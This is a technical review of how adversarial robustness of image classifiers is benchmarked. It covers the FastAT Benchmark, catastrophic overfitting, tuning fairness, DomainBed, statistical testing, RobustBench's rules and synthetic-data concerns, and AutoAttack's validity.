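Few groups have the resources to train large networks from random weights, so many fine-tune a published network, continuing its training on their own data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this step by testing every combination of 40 pre-trained networks, two training losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES), three fine-tuning methods and six small image datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Unlike RobustART, it tunes the hyperparameters of each configuration separately.

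Training always used ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255, and testing used clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions. The study combines results from 30 pairs of dataset and test into a Borda score. For each pair, it ranks the 80 combinations of network and loss and gives each combination one point for every combination below it, so the maximum score is 30 × 79 = 2,370. ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES came first with 2,281 points after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, and CNNs gave the best result on all six datasets. The score mixes all five kinds of test, so it doesn't show whether ConvNeXt-B also leads on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, where Singh and colleagues found that ViT-B did better.

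The study uses analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, to test whether components interact. The loss interacts with the architecture. TRADES has a clear advantage for CNNs and for hybrids, which mix convolution with attention, but the two losses perform about equally on pure Transformers. The advantage of TRADES also grows with network size.

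The best choice of pre-training depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when it changed only the last layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Last-layer training and full fine-tuning have different winners, but their rankings correlate well across all 80 combinations, so *A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends last-layer training as a low-compute way to estimate how networks will rank after full fine-tuning.

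The design doesn't include every combination of architecture and pre-training, because nobody has published them all. Twenty of the 40 networks had ordinary supervised pre-training and five had adversarial pre-training, but none of those five is small. Since large networks generally did better, the two groups' averages can't be compared directly.

The study also reports that changing the loss between adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning can help, since networks with a changed loss came first on five of six datasets. But all five adversarially pre-trained networks had used ordinary adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which did better overall anyway. The statistical evidence is also weak. Each network appears once with each loss, so a changed loss would come first on at least five of six datasets by chance with probability 7/64, or about 0.11,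 while the study gives 0.041. Adding networks pre-trained with TRADES and fine-tuning them with both losses would separate the effect of changing the loss from the effect of TRADES.

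## Is one fixed recipe fair to every training method?

The training method is a component too, and Pan and Yao compare 21 training methods in the FastAT Benchmark. Most are fast versions of adversarial training, which try to match PGD training with less computation. Every method gets the same network, recipe and attacks. The shared recipe can make the comparison unfair, because a recipe that suits one method can ruin another. Fast methods are easy to ruin because their training sometimes collapses.

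### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training creates its adversarial images with FGSM instead of PGD, which reduces the forward and backward passes per batch from about eleven to two. FGSM's single step is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack if the loss rises at a constant rate over the whole distance ε, but it can miss the worst perturbation if the loss surface curves.

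Some single-step runs end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists FGSM but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weak attack would also have missed the collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* points out.

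Researchers explain the collapse in several ways. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, the FGSM step starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced the LIET method, argues that the perturbations contain information about the correct label, which the network uses as a shortcut. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor attack, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern in its input.

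Most fast methods are designed to prevent the collapse. FGSM-RS starts the attack from a random point. N-FGSM adds more noise and, as *SORA* explains, leaves out the clipping step. GradAlign and ELLE add penalties that keep the loss surface close to linear.

The recipe also affects the collapse. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) set weight decay to zero because this made the collapse easy to reproduce. A benchmark with one recipe therefore measures how often each method collapses under that recipe, and the results could change with another.

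### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao re-implemented all the methods in one retraining harness, with a shared settings file and a small extra file for each method. They use ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They forbid extra or synthetic training images, train each method with three seeds, and report accuracy under several attacks, along with training time and memory use.

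The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack over the three seeds, for ten of the 21 methods. The last column is the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 |
| PGD training | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
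| NU-AT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 |
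| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 2,943 |

The best fast methods come within a point of PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10, in about 40% of the time. Pan and Yao conclude that the ranking is broadly similar on all three datasets, but NU-AT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 and the worst method in the benchmark's tables for both harder datasets.

ELLE's score of 32.46% is an average that probably no single run came close to. If two runs score a and the third scores b, the mean is (2a + b)/3 and the standard deviation is |a − b|/√3. Solving for ELLE gives about 47% for two runs and 3% for the third. The same calculation for the other attacks gives a profile of the failed run:

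| Test | Two runs, each about (%) | Third run, about (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73 | 88 |
| PGD-10 | 53 | 47 |
| PGD-50 | 52 | 37 |
| CR Attack | 47 | 25 |
| AutoAttack | 47 | 3 |

The third run looks like catastrophic overfitting, with high clean accuracy and hardly any real robustness. The benchmark's stopping rule didn't catch it because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and this network still scored about 47% under PGD-10. It also kept about 25% accuracy under CR Attack, which Pan helped develop, but only 3% under AutoAttack.

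The benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet table has no row for N-AAER, another unstable method, which penalises the abnormal images seen before a collapse. Pan later listed it at 8.74 ± 11.65. Three runs could only produce these numbers if one of them scored about 22%, more than any method in the table, so the result fits two runs better, one at about 17% and one at about 0.5%.

### Weight averaging for all methods but one

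Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, so neither gives any method an advantage. But the benchmark lists PGD training both with and without weight averaging, and the two versions differ by 6.16 points on CIFAR-10.

The memory figures suggest that plain PGD training is the only method without weight averaging. It used 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, and every other method used at least 1.39 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels, the gap between the two versions of PGD training is again 0.09 GB. An extra copy of the weights would explain this, because its size doesn't depend on image size.

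Whether the fast methods beat PGD training depends largely on whether the PGD baseline uses averaged weights. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, one of them by only 0.01 points. None beats PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet only LIET does, by 0.11 points. Pan and Yao write that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the evidence for "surpass" comes almost entirely from comparisons with the version without averaging.

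Averaging also helps some methods more than others. In the benchmark's training logs, Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the ordinary weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed later in four of these runs and not at all in the other seven. Averaging can therefore make an unstable method look stable. It offers less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check.

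Weight averaging can also interact with other parts of the recipe. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that data augmentation can make networks significantly more robust when combined with weight averaging, contrary to earlier findings. Applying averaging to every method is consistent, but the methods may not benefit equally.

### Why plain PGD training scored four points lower

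The benchmark's 44.33% for plain PGD training is 4.18 points below Pang and colleagues' 48.51%. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 128 images per batch. The table lists the known differences.

| | Pan and Yao | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 110 |
| Learning rate | One-cycle schedule (rises, then falls smoothly) | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 |
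| Label smoothing | 0.4 | None |
| Images for choosing the checkpoint | 1,000 held out from training | No held-out set mentioned |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 85.35 | 82.52 |
| PGD-10 (%) | 48.35 | 53.58 |
| AutoAttack (%) | 44.33 | 48.51 |

Label smoothing is an unlikely cause, because Pang and colleagues tested the same value of 0.4 and got 48.83%, slightly more than without smoothing. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images probably matters little too, since it lowered Rice and colleagues' result by only 0.2 points.

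The learning rate schedule is the most likely cause. Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules gave worse best checkpoints than abrupt drops. The benchmark's network also has higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, as expected if it trained too long at low learning rates. The benchmark paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps used in training, so a weaker training attack could also be the cause. Rerunning the benchmark's PGD training with the schedule of Pang and colleagues would show whether the schedule is responsible.

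Pang and colleagues credit Wong and colleagues, who introduced FGSM-RS, with showing that the one-cycle schedule was critical to its success. The shared recipe may therefore suit fast methods better than plain PGD training. With averaging, however, the same recipe gave PGD training 50.49%, two points above the score of Pang and colleagues, so neither recipe is better in general.

### Identical settings or equal tuning effort

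A fair comparison commonly means giving every method either identical settings or the same amount of tuning, which may lead to different settings. Pang and colleagues allow for both in their closing advice to tune the settings on validation images or follow a well-tested setup.

The argument for identical settings is that only the method changes, which is the simplest way to control a comparison. Each method needs only one run per seed, and nobody can give their own method extra tuning. This second point matters in the FastAT Benchmark because LIET, three variants of FGSM-UAP and CR Attack are all Pan's own work. The results are also useful to readers who have no time for tuning and want a method that works with standard settings.

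The argument against a fixed recipe is that its settings may be good for some methods and bad for others. The same change in weight decay improved four methods by between 1 and 3.5 points. Many methods also have their own settings, which a shared recipe can't supply.

NU-AT shows how much one such setting can matter. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* to close the gap between single-step and multi-step training. It penalises the difference between a network's logits on clean and adversarial images, measured over the whole batch with the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Pan combined this penalty with a simpler one in a new method and varied the weight of the nuclear-norm term on CIFAR-100.

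| Weight of the nuclear-norm term | Seeds | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 11.20 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 25.45 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 27.12 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 27.15 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 26.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22.44 |
| 0 | 3 | 25.70 |

A weight of 4.0 works well for the new method on CIFAR-10 but ruins it on CIFAR-100, where NU-AT failed in a similar way. NU-AT's 14.41% may therefore reflect a badly chosen weight. The evidence is indirect because Pan tuned the new method and didn't retrain NU-AT with smaller weights. The single run at a weight of 0.5 also scored lower than all three runs without the term, so at least one of these scores may reflect an unlucky seed.

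Pan's method beats LIET on CIFAR-100 by 27.15% to 26.64%, but Pan took LIET's score from the benchmark without retuning LIET. Pan also reports AutoAttack accuracy for the weight sweep and mentions no separate validation score for choosing the weight, so the chosen value may be slightly overfit to the test images. Equal tuning effort is meant to prevent this kind of unfair comparison.

Equal tuning needs far more compute. Training all 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours, based on the benchmark's times. Trying 20 settings for each method and running the whole search three times would take about 43 days.

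Giving every method the same number of trials also favours methods with fewer settings. Suppose a third of the values searched for each setting are good. With 20 random trials, a method with one setting is almost certain to try a good value. A method with three settings needs good values for all three in the same trial, and the chance of that happening at least once is 53%. With five settings the chance is 8%. The choice of search ranges can therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of a shared recipe.

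### DomainBed

The best-known test of equal tuning comes from domain generalization, which studies changes in the source of the data, with no attacker involved. A network trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then has to classify images from a new one, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a harness called DomainBed to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven datasets.

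For each method and test domain, the researchers drew 20 random settings, trained a network with each and kept the best. They then repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a method couldn't win through one lucky search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

They also compared three rules for choosing the best network. The rules use validation images from the training domains, from one training domain left out at a time, or from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last rule an "oracle" and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

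| Method | Training domains (%) | One domain left out (%) | Test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. PACS has the four domains in the example above. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to tuning and to using a larger network and stronger data augmentation than most earlier work. They add that some specialised methods might improve with similar techniques.

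The rule for choosing a method's settings can create a gain by itself. On Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits, IRM scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training when the researchers chose settings using data from the test domain. When they used data from the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless its inventors also specify how to choose its settings.

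Later researchers kept the harness but changed the search, mostly to reduce computation. *SWAD* (2021) puts the number of networks at 58,000, or about 4,142 per method, which implies 14 methods instead of the original nine. For its own comparisons, it reduced the shared settings to 18 combinations and reused the best settings from one data split for the others. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) replaced random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try.

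*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) departed further from the original protocol. Its method has three extra settings, and its researchers found DomainBed's search too computationally demanding, so they chose settings by accuracy on the test domain. They compared their results with DomainBed's scores under the same rule, which keeps the comparison even, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had rejected that rule for benchmarking.

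### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a fair comparison can produce a gap by chance. A test set is a sample of all possible images, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on N images, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.50 points with 10,000 images and 1.58 points with 1,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so the interval around a score of 50% is roughly 49% to 51% with 10,000 images and 47% to 53% with 1,000. The wider interval matters in the FastAT Benchmark because Pan and Yao choose the final checkpoint on 1,000 images for the two CIFAR datasets.

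Comparing two models on the same images is more precise because the models tend to fail on the same ones. Pan recorded which of 500 images each of 16 healthy models classified correctly under AutoAttack, and the average correlation between two models was 0.82. If each result is either right or wrong, two models with this correlation and accuracy near 50% disagree on about 9% of the images. The next table gives the standard errors in points.

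| Test images | One score | Difference between two models, different images | Difference between two models, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 0.95 |

A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. McNemar's test calculates

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

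and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. PGD training with averaged weights beats NU-AT by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10, or 39 images. If two such models disagreed on 901 images, with b = 470 and c = 431, z would be 1.30, which is not significant. If they disagreed on only 301, the same gap of 39 images would give 2.25. The two accuracy scores alone can't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to store results per image.

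### Why three seeds are few

A paired test compares two trained networks, but a researcher usually wants to compare two methods. Training with another seed would give a different network, so the comparison must also account for the variation between seeds. In the benchmark, this variation is 0.15 points for PGD training with averaged weights and 0.18 for NU-AT. Both are smaller than the sampling error of 0.50 because the networks from every seed are tested on the same 10,000 images. Seeds and test images are separate sources of error, so a small spread between seeds does not show how a method would do on new images.

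With three runs for each method, the gap of 0.39 points gives a t-statistic of 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.78. NU-AT's lead of 0.11 points over LIET gives a t-statistic of 0.8, which is too small to show which of them is better. The 21 methods form 210 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, about ten pairs would pass a 5% test by chance.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The 95% margin around the mean is 2.5 measured standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

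None of this arithmetic works for a method that sometimes collapses, because its scores fall into two separate groups. The individual scores and the number of failures are more informative than a mean, and Pan lists every seed separately for the new method. That method has a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops. It collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard and in none of the four with it.

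Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. For n successful runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 63% for three runs. Showing that a method collapses in fewer than 5% of runs takes 59 runs without a single failure. For NU-AT on CIFAR-10, that would be about two days of training.

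## What do public leaderboards control, and what do they leave open?

The FastAT Benchmark retrains every method it compares, while RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks finished models by their accuracy under attack. As of April 2026, its list for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 had 99 entries, ranging from 73.71% for the top model to 0.0% for an ordinary network at the bottom.

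### The rules of RobustBench

The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on every model, independently of the group that trained it. Each list has a fixed threat model. CIFAR-100 has the same perturbation budgets as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defense:

- Models with zero gradients, such as those that round their input to a few levels. This leaves only attacks that use the outputs, which are weaker.
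- Models with random parts. The same image can get a different answer on each run, so robust accuracy no longer means the same thing, and the gradient becomes noisy.
- Models that run an optimization loop for every prediction. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues exclude these kinds of defenses because such defenses often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model much more robust. No standard attack works reliably on all of them, so each would need its own adaptive attack. The group accepts that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and says it will lift them if a reliable standard test appears. According to the project's description, such defenses rarely help, except for those with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. The rule against randomness would also exclude the model of Habibi and colleagues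 that scored 76.63% with a random internal state.

The control isn't perfect. Seven of the 99 entries use a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. In May 2022, a correction to how the benchmark prepared images for its ImageNet corruption test swapped the top two models on that list.

### The column for stronger attacks

AutoAttack flags its results when they may be unreliable, and RobustBench shows the flag next to the score. Croce and colleagues then run further attacks and invite outsiders to do the same. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy from any attack in a column called "best known robust accuracy" and ranks models by it.

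The conclusions about several components change when this column is considered. Four entries each add one part to a network that is also on a leaderboard, so each entry and its original network are close to a controlled variation. MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a trained network to suppress some of the variation in its features. A neural ODE block is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The last row comes from the CIFAR-100 list.

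| Original network | Added part | Original, AutoAttack (%) | With the part, AutoAttack (%) | With the part, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWRN-70-16 | MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | Neural ODE block | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| WRN-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | MeanSparse | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Every added part appears to improve robustness under AutoAttack, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but the models with added parts are all less robust than the originals under the stronger attacks, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. MeanSparse would have ranked first on both lists without the extra column.

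The stronger attacks used familiar methods. The attackers ran APGD with both of its losses against MeanSparse and replaced the new operator with a simple stand-in during the backward pass. They attacked the neural ODE block by computing adversarial images on the original network and trying them on the extended one.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, outside attacks have barely improved on AutoAttack. Where the two lists give a lower figure for such a network, the difference is at most 0.13 points. The column still has a weakness, because attackers don't spend the same effort on every entry. The top model has 73.71% in both columns, which could mean that stronger attacks failed or that few people have tried them.

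### Five models without "extra data"

A separate column marks models trained on extra data, usually additional real photographs, which give a clear advantage. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists two entries by Gowal and colleagues with the same WRN-70-16 architecture, which scored 57.14% without external data and 65.87% with it.

RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data if their generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but it mentions them in a note under the paper's title. All five models in the table below therefore have a "no" in the extra data column. The first two come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024), the next two from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023), and the last is the TRADES model of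 Pang and colleagues.

| Rank | Network | Parameters (millions) | Images seen in training, with repeats (millions) | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 500 | 14.3 | 73.71 |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 79 | About 340 | 2.1 | 71.59 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 2.1 | 70.69 |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 36 | 120 | 0.3 | 67.31 |
| 61 | WRN-34-20 | 184 | 5.5 | 0.08 | 54.39 |

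The compute column uses the formula 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of images it sees. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this formula to their own runs. By this estimate, the first model took about 180 times as much compute as the last.

With differences this large, a higher rank is evidence for the whole model, not for any one component. For example, a small PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images ranks 37th at 58.50%, while the much larger WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images ranks 47th at 57.14%. A reader who took the list as a ranking of architectures would conclude that the smaller network is better.

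Bartoldson and colleagues did isolate one of these factors. They trained more than 200 combinations of network size, number of images and image quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the part that remains however large both become. At a fixed amount of compute, a larger network trains on fewer images, so an intermediate size is best. According to the formula, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its compute. The WRN-82-8, with less than a third of the parameters and about the same compute, scored 0.90 points higher.

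### The fifth-ranked model, part by part

Wang and colleagues ran enough ablations (tests that change or remove one part) to attribute most of their model's score to specific parts. They started from the pipeline of Rebuffi and colleagues and replaced its image generator with EDM, a newer one. They kept every epoch at 50,000 images whether or not some were synthetic, so adding synthetic images did not lengthen training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Each row is a separate comparison, using a WRN-28-10 unless noted.

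| What changed | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images → 1 million | 54.37 | 63.35 | 8.98 |
| 1 million synthetic images → 50 million | 63.35 | 64.53 | 1.18 |
| 400 epochs → 2,400, with 20 million synthetic images | 63.69 | 67.31 | 3.62 |
| WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16, with 1 million synthetic images | 63.35 | 65.54 | 2.19 |

The final model combines the larger network with 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs of training. The first million synthetic images brought by far the largest gain, four times the gain from the larger network.

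Longer training helps only when the training data includes synthetic images. Wang and colleagues trained with and without synthetic images for two lengths of time and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

| Synthetic images | 400 epochs (%) | 800 epochs (%) | Effect of longer training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.57 | 53.13 | −1.44 |
| 20 million | 63.69 | 65.66 | +1.97 |

The interaction is 3.41 points, larger than either effect of training length. Robust overfitting explains much of it. Without synthetic images, accuracy in the 400-epoch run fell from 54.57% at the best checkpoint to 44.89% at the last. With 20 million synthetic images it didn't fall, so early stopping hardly mattered, though it had decided many earlier comparisons.

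The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. A common measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match. Reducing the generator from 20 sampling steps to 5 raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to about 57%, which was still higher than without generated images.

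The paper's headline gain of 4.58 points is over an earlier WRN-70-16 that scored 66.11%. Both models had the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, and the older one was trained on twice as many synthetic images, so the better generator is the most likely cause of the gain. The leaderboard shows both scores without these details.

None of these gains is likely to be due to chance, because five runs of the 63.35% setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12. Small differences in the recipe can still matter. Two of the paper's experiments used 5 million synthetic images and 512 images per batch, but one reached 64.05% and the other 65.21%. The share of real images in each batch may have differed between them.

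### Synthetic images that resemble the test set

If a generator trained only on the training images produces tens of millions of pictures, some will closely resemble individual test images by chance. Pan, Tang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) that this gives models trained on those pictures an unfair advantage, since they in effect train on near-duplicates of test images.

They compared images by their features, the internal representation that a network computes, and report that synthetic datasets were significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images were. They also report that the test images that gained most from synthetic training had the closest synthetic matches, and that training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar, could give robustness comparable to training on the full set. Pan and Yao later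 banned synthetic images from the FastAT Benchmark.

The third finding doesn't prove that the scores are inflated. Choosing the images most similar to the test set requires access to the test set, and no leaderboard entry is known to have selected images this way. The experiment shows which synthetic images help on this test. Those images might help just as much on new photographs from the same source, which would mean the model has learned the task better.

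An experiment in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) fits this more innocent explanation. The paper sorted 6 million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real CIFAR-10 data in general, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4% between the closest and most distant groups. Similarity to real images therefore seems to help even when nobody selects images for their similarity to the test set. To separate the two explanations, someone could collect new test images after the generator had finished and check whether models trained on synthetic data lose more accuracy on them than other models do.

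The risk of a real leak is greater when the generator was trained on a larger dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained only on that dataset's training images. With a generator trained on ImageNet, they reached 31.30% in the same number of epochs. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so this generator may have been trained on some of the test images.

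Synthetic data has also helped less on larger images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use it on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. The gains at the top of the CIFAR-10 list are therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on larger images.

### Is an attack at 8/255 realistic?

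Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple program can detect the changes, so these attacks would rarely succeed in practice.

Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which describes it as a sum of regular wave patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier such as a random forest. A second version does the same with the network's internal activations. They then measured how often an attack both fools the network and escapes the detector:

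success under detection = success rate × share of attacked images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, when the detector was a random forest that used only the images, AutoAttack fooled the network every time but evaded the detector 0% of the time. DeepFool and the C&W attack, which look for small perturbations, evaded it 53.3% and 42.7% of the time.

Larger images made AutoAttack easier to detect. It went undetected 11.0% of the time on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and 4.3% of the time at 64 × 64. The rate for the C&W attack stayed almost constant, at 48.3% and 46.0%. AutoAttack remained just as effective against the network itself, fooling it on every image at both sizes.

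These results support a narrower conclusion than the objection suggests. Lorenz and colleagues attacked a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training, which tiny perturbations can fool. Attacks that search for the smallest change, such as DeepFool and C&W, are hard to detect on such a network. Fooling the robust models on the leaderboard takes much larger changes, so these attacks might be easier to detect there.

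Their measure also doesn't count false alarms. If each test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported scores imply that the detector flagged about 8% of the clean images in the AutoAttack test. In the DeepFool test, it flagged about 42% of the clean images and 47% of the attacked ones, which is little better than guessing.

The most important reply is that AutoAttack did not target the detector. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows about the detector and can look for an image that fools both it and the classifier. A random forest has no useful gradient, but the attacker can train a similar detector that has one, or use an attack that needs only the outputs. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack cut the accuracy of another detector-based defense from 77% to 1%. Until somebody attacks the Fourier detector in this way, its success against AutoAttack is weak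 evidence that it is secure.

Lorenz and colleagues also suspect that AutoAttack changes images so much that their original labels no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues provide some support for this. They showed the 2,629 images that fooled their best model to three people and GPT-4, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the right class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were no longer valid. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly looked like a different class.

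If people also recognised the 7,371 images that the model got right, average human accuracy on the attacked images would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and its three participants all belonged to the research team. The correction is also hard to apply to a leaderboard, because AutoAttack creates different images for each model.

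The human result agrees with the fitted formula, which gives a remaining loss E of 0.48, or about 90% accuracy, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. A score of 100% is therefore probably out of reach on this test, and the top models have less room to improve than their scores suggest.

### Do minimum-norm ensembles change the ranking?

The other objection to AutoAttack is that it might be too weak. *Adversarial Frontiers* replaces it with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which give the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

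A simple algorithm builds the ensembles, starting with no attacks. In each round, it gives more queries to whichever attack most improves average optimality per added query. It can also use queries for restarts from random points or for runs aimed at particular wrong classes. It stops when it reaches the limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. The algorithm used 17 models to choose the ensembles, and the paper tested them on 13 others.

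At the usual budgets, the results depend on the distance measure. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 new models. A positive number means the ensemble found more adversarial examples.

| Distance | Models on which the ensemble was at least as strong | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness under ℓ2. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the setting of the main leaderboard, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and needed fewer than 7,000 queries.

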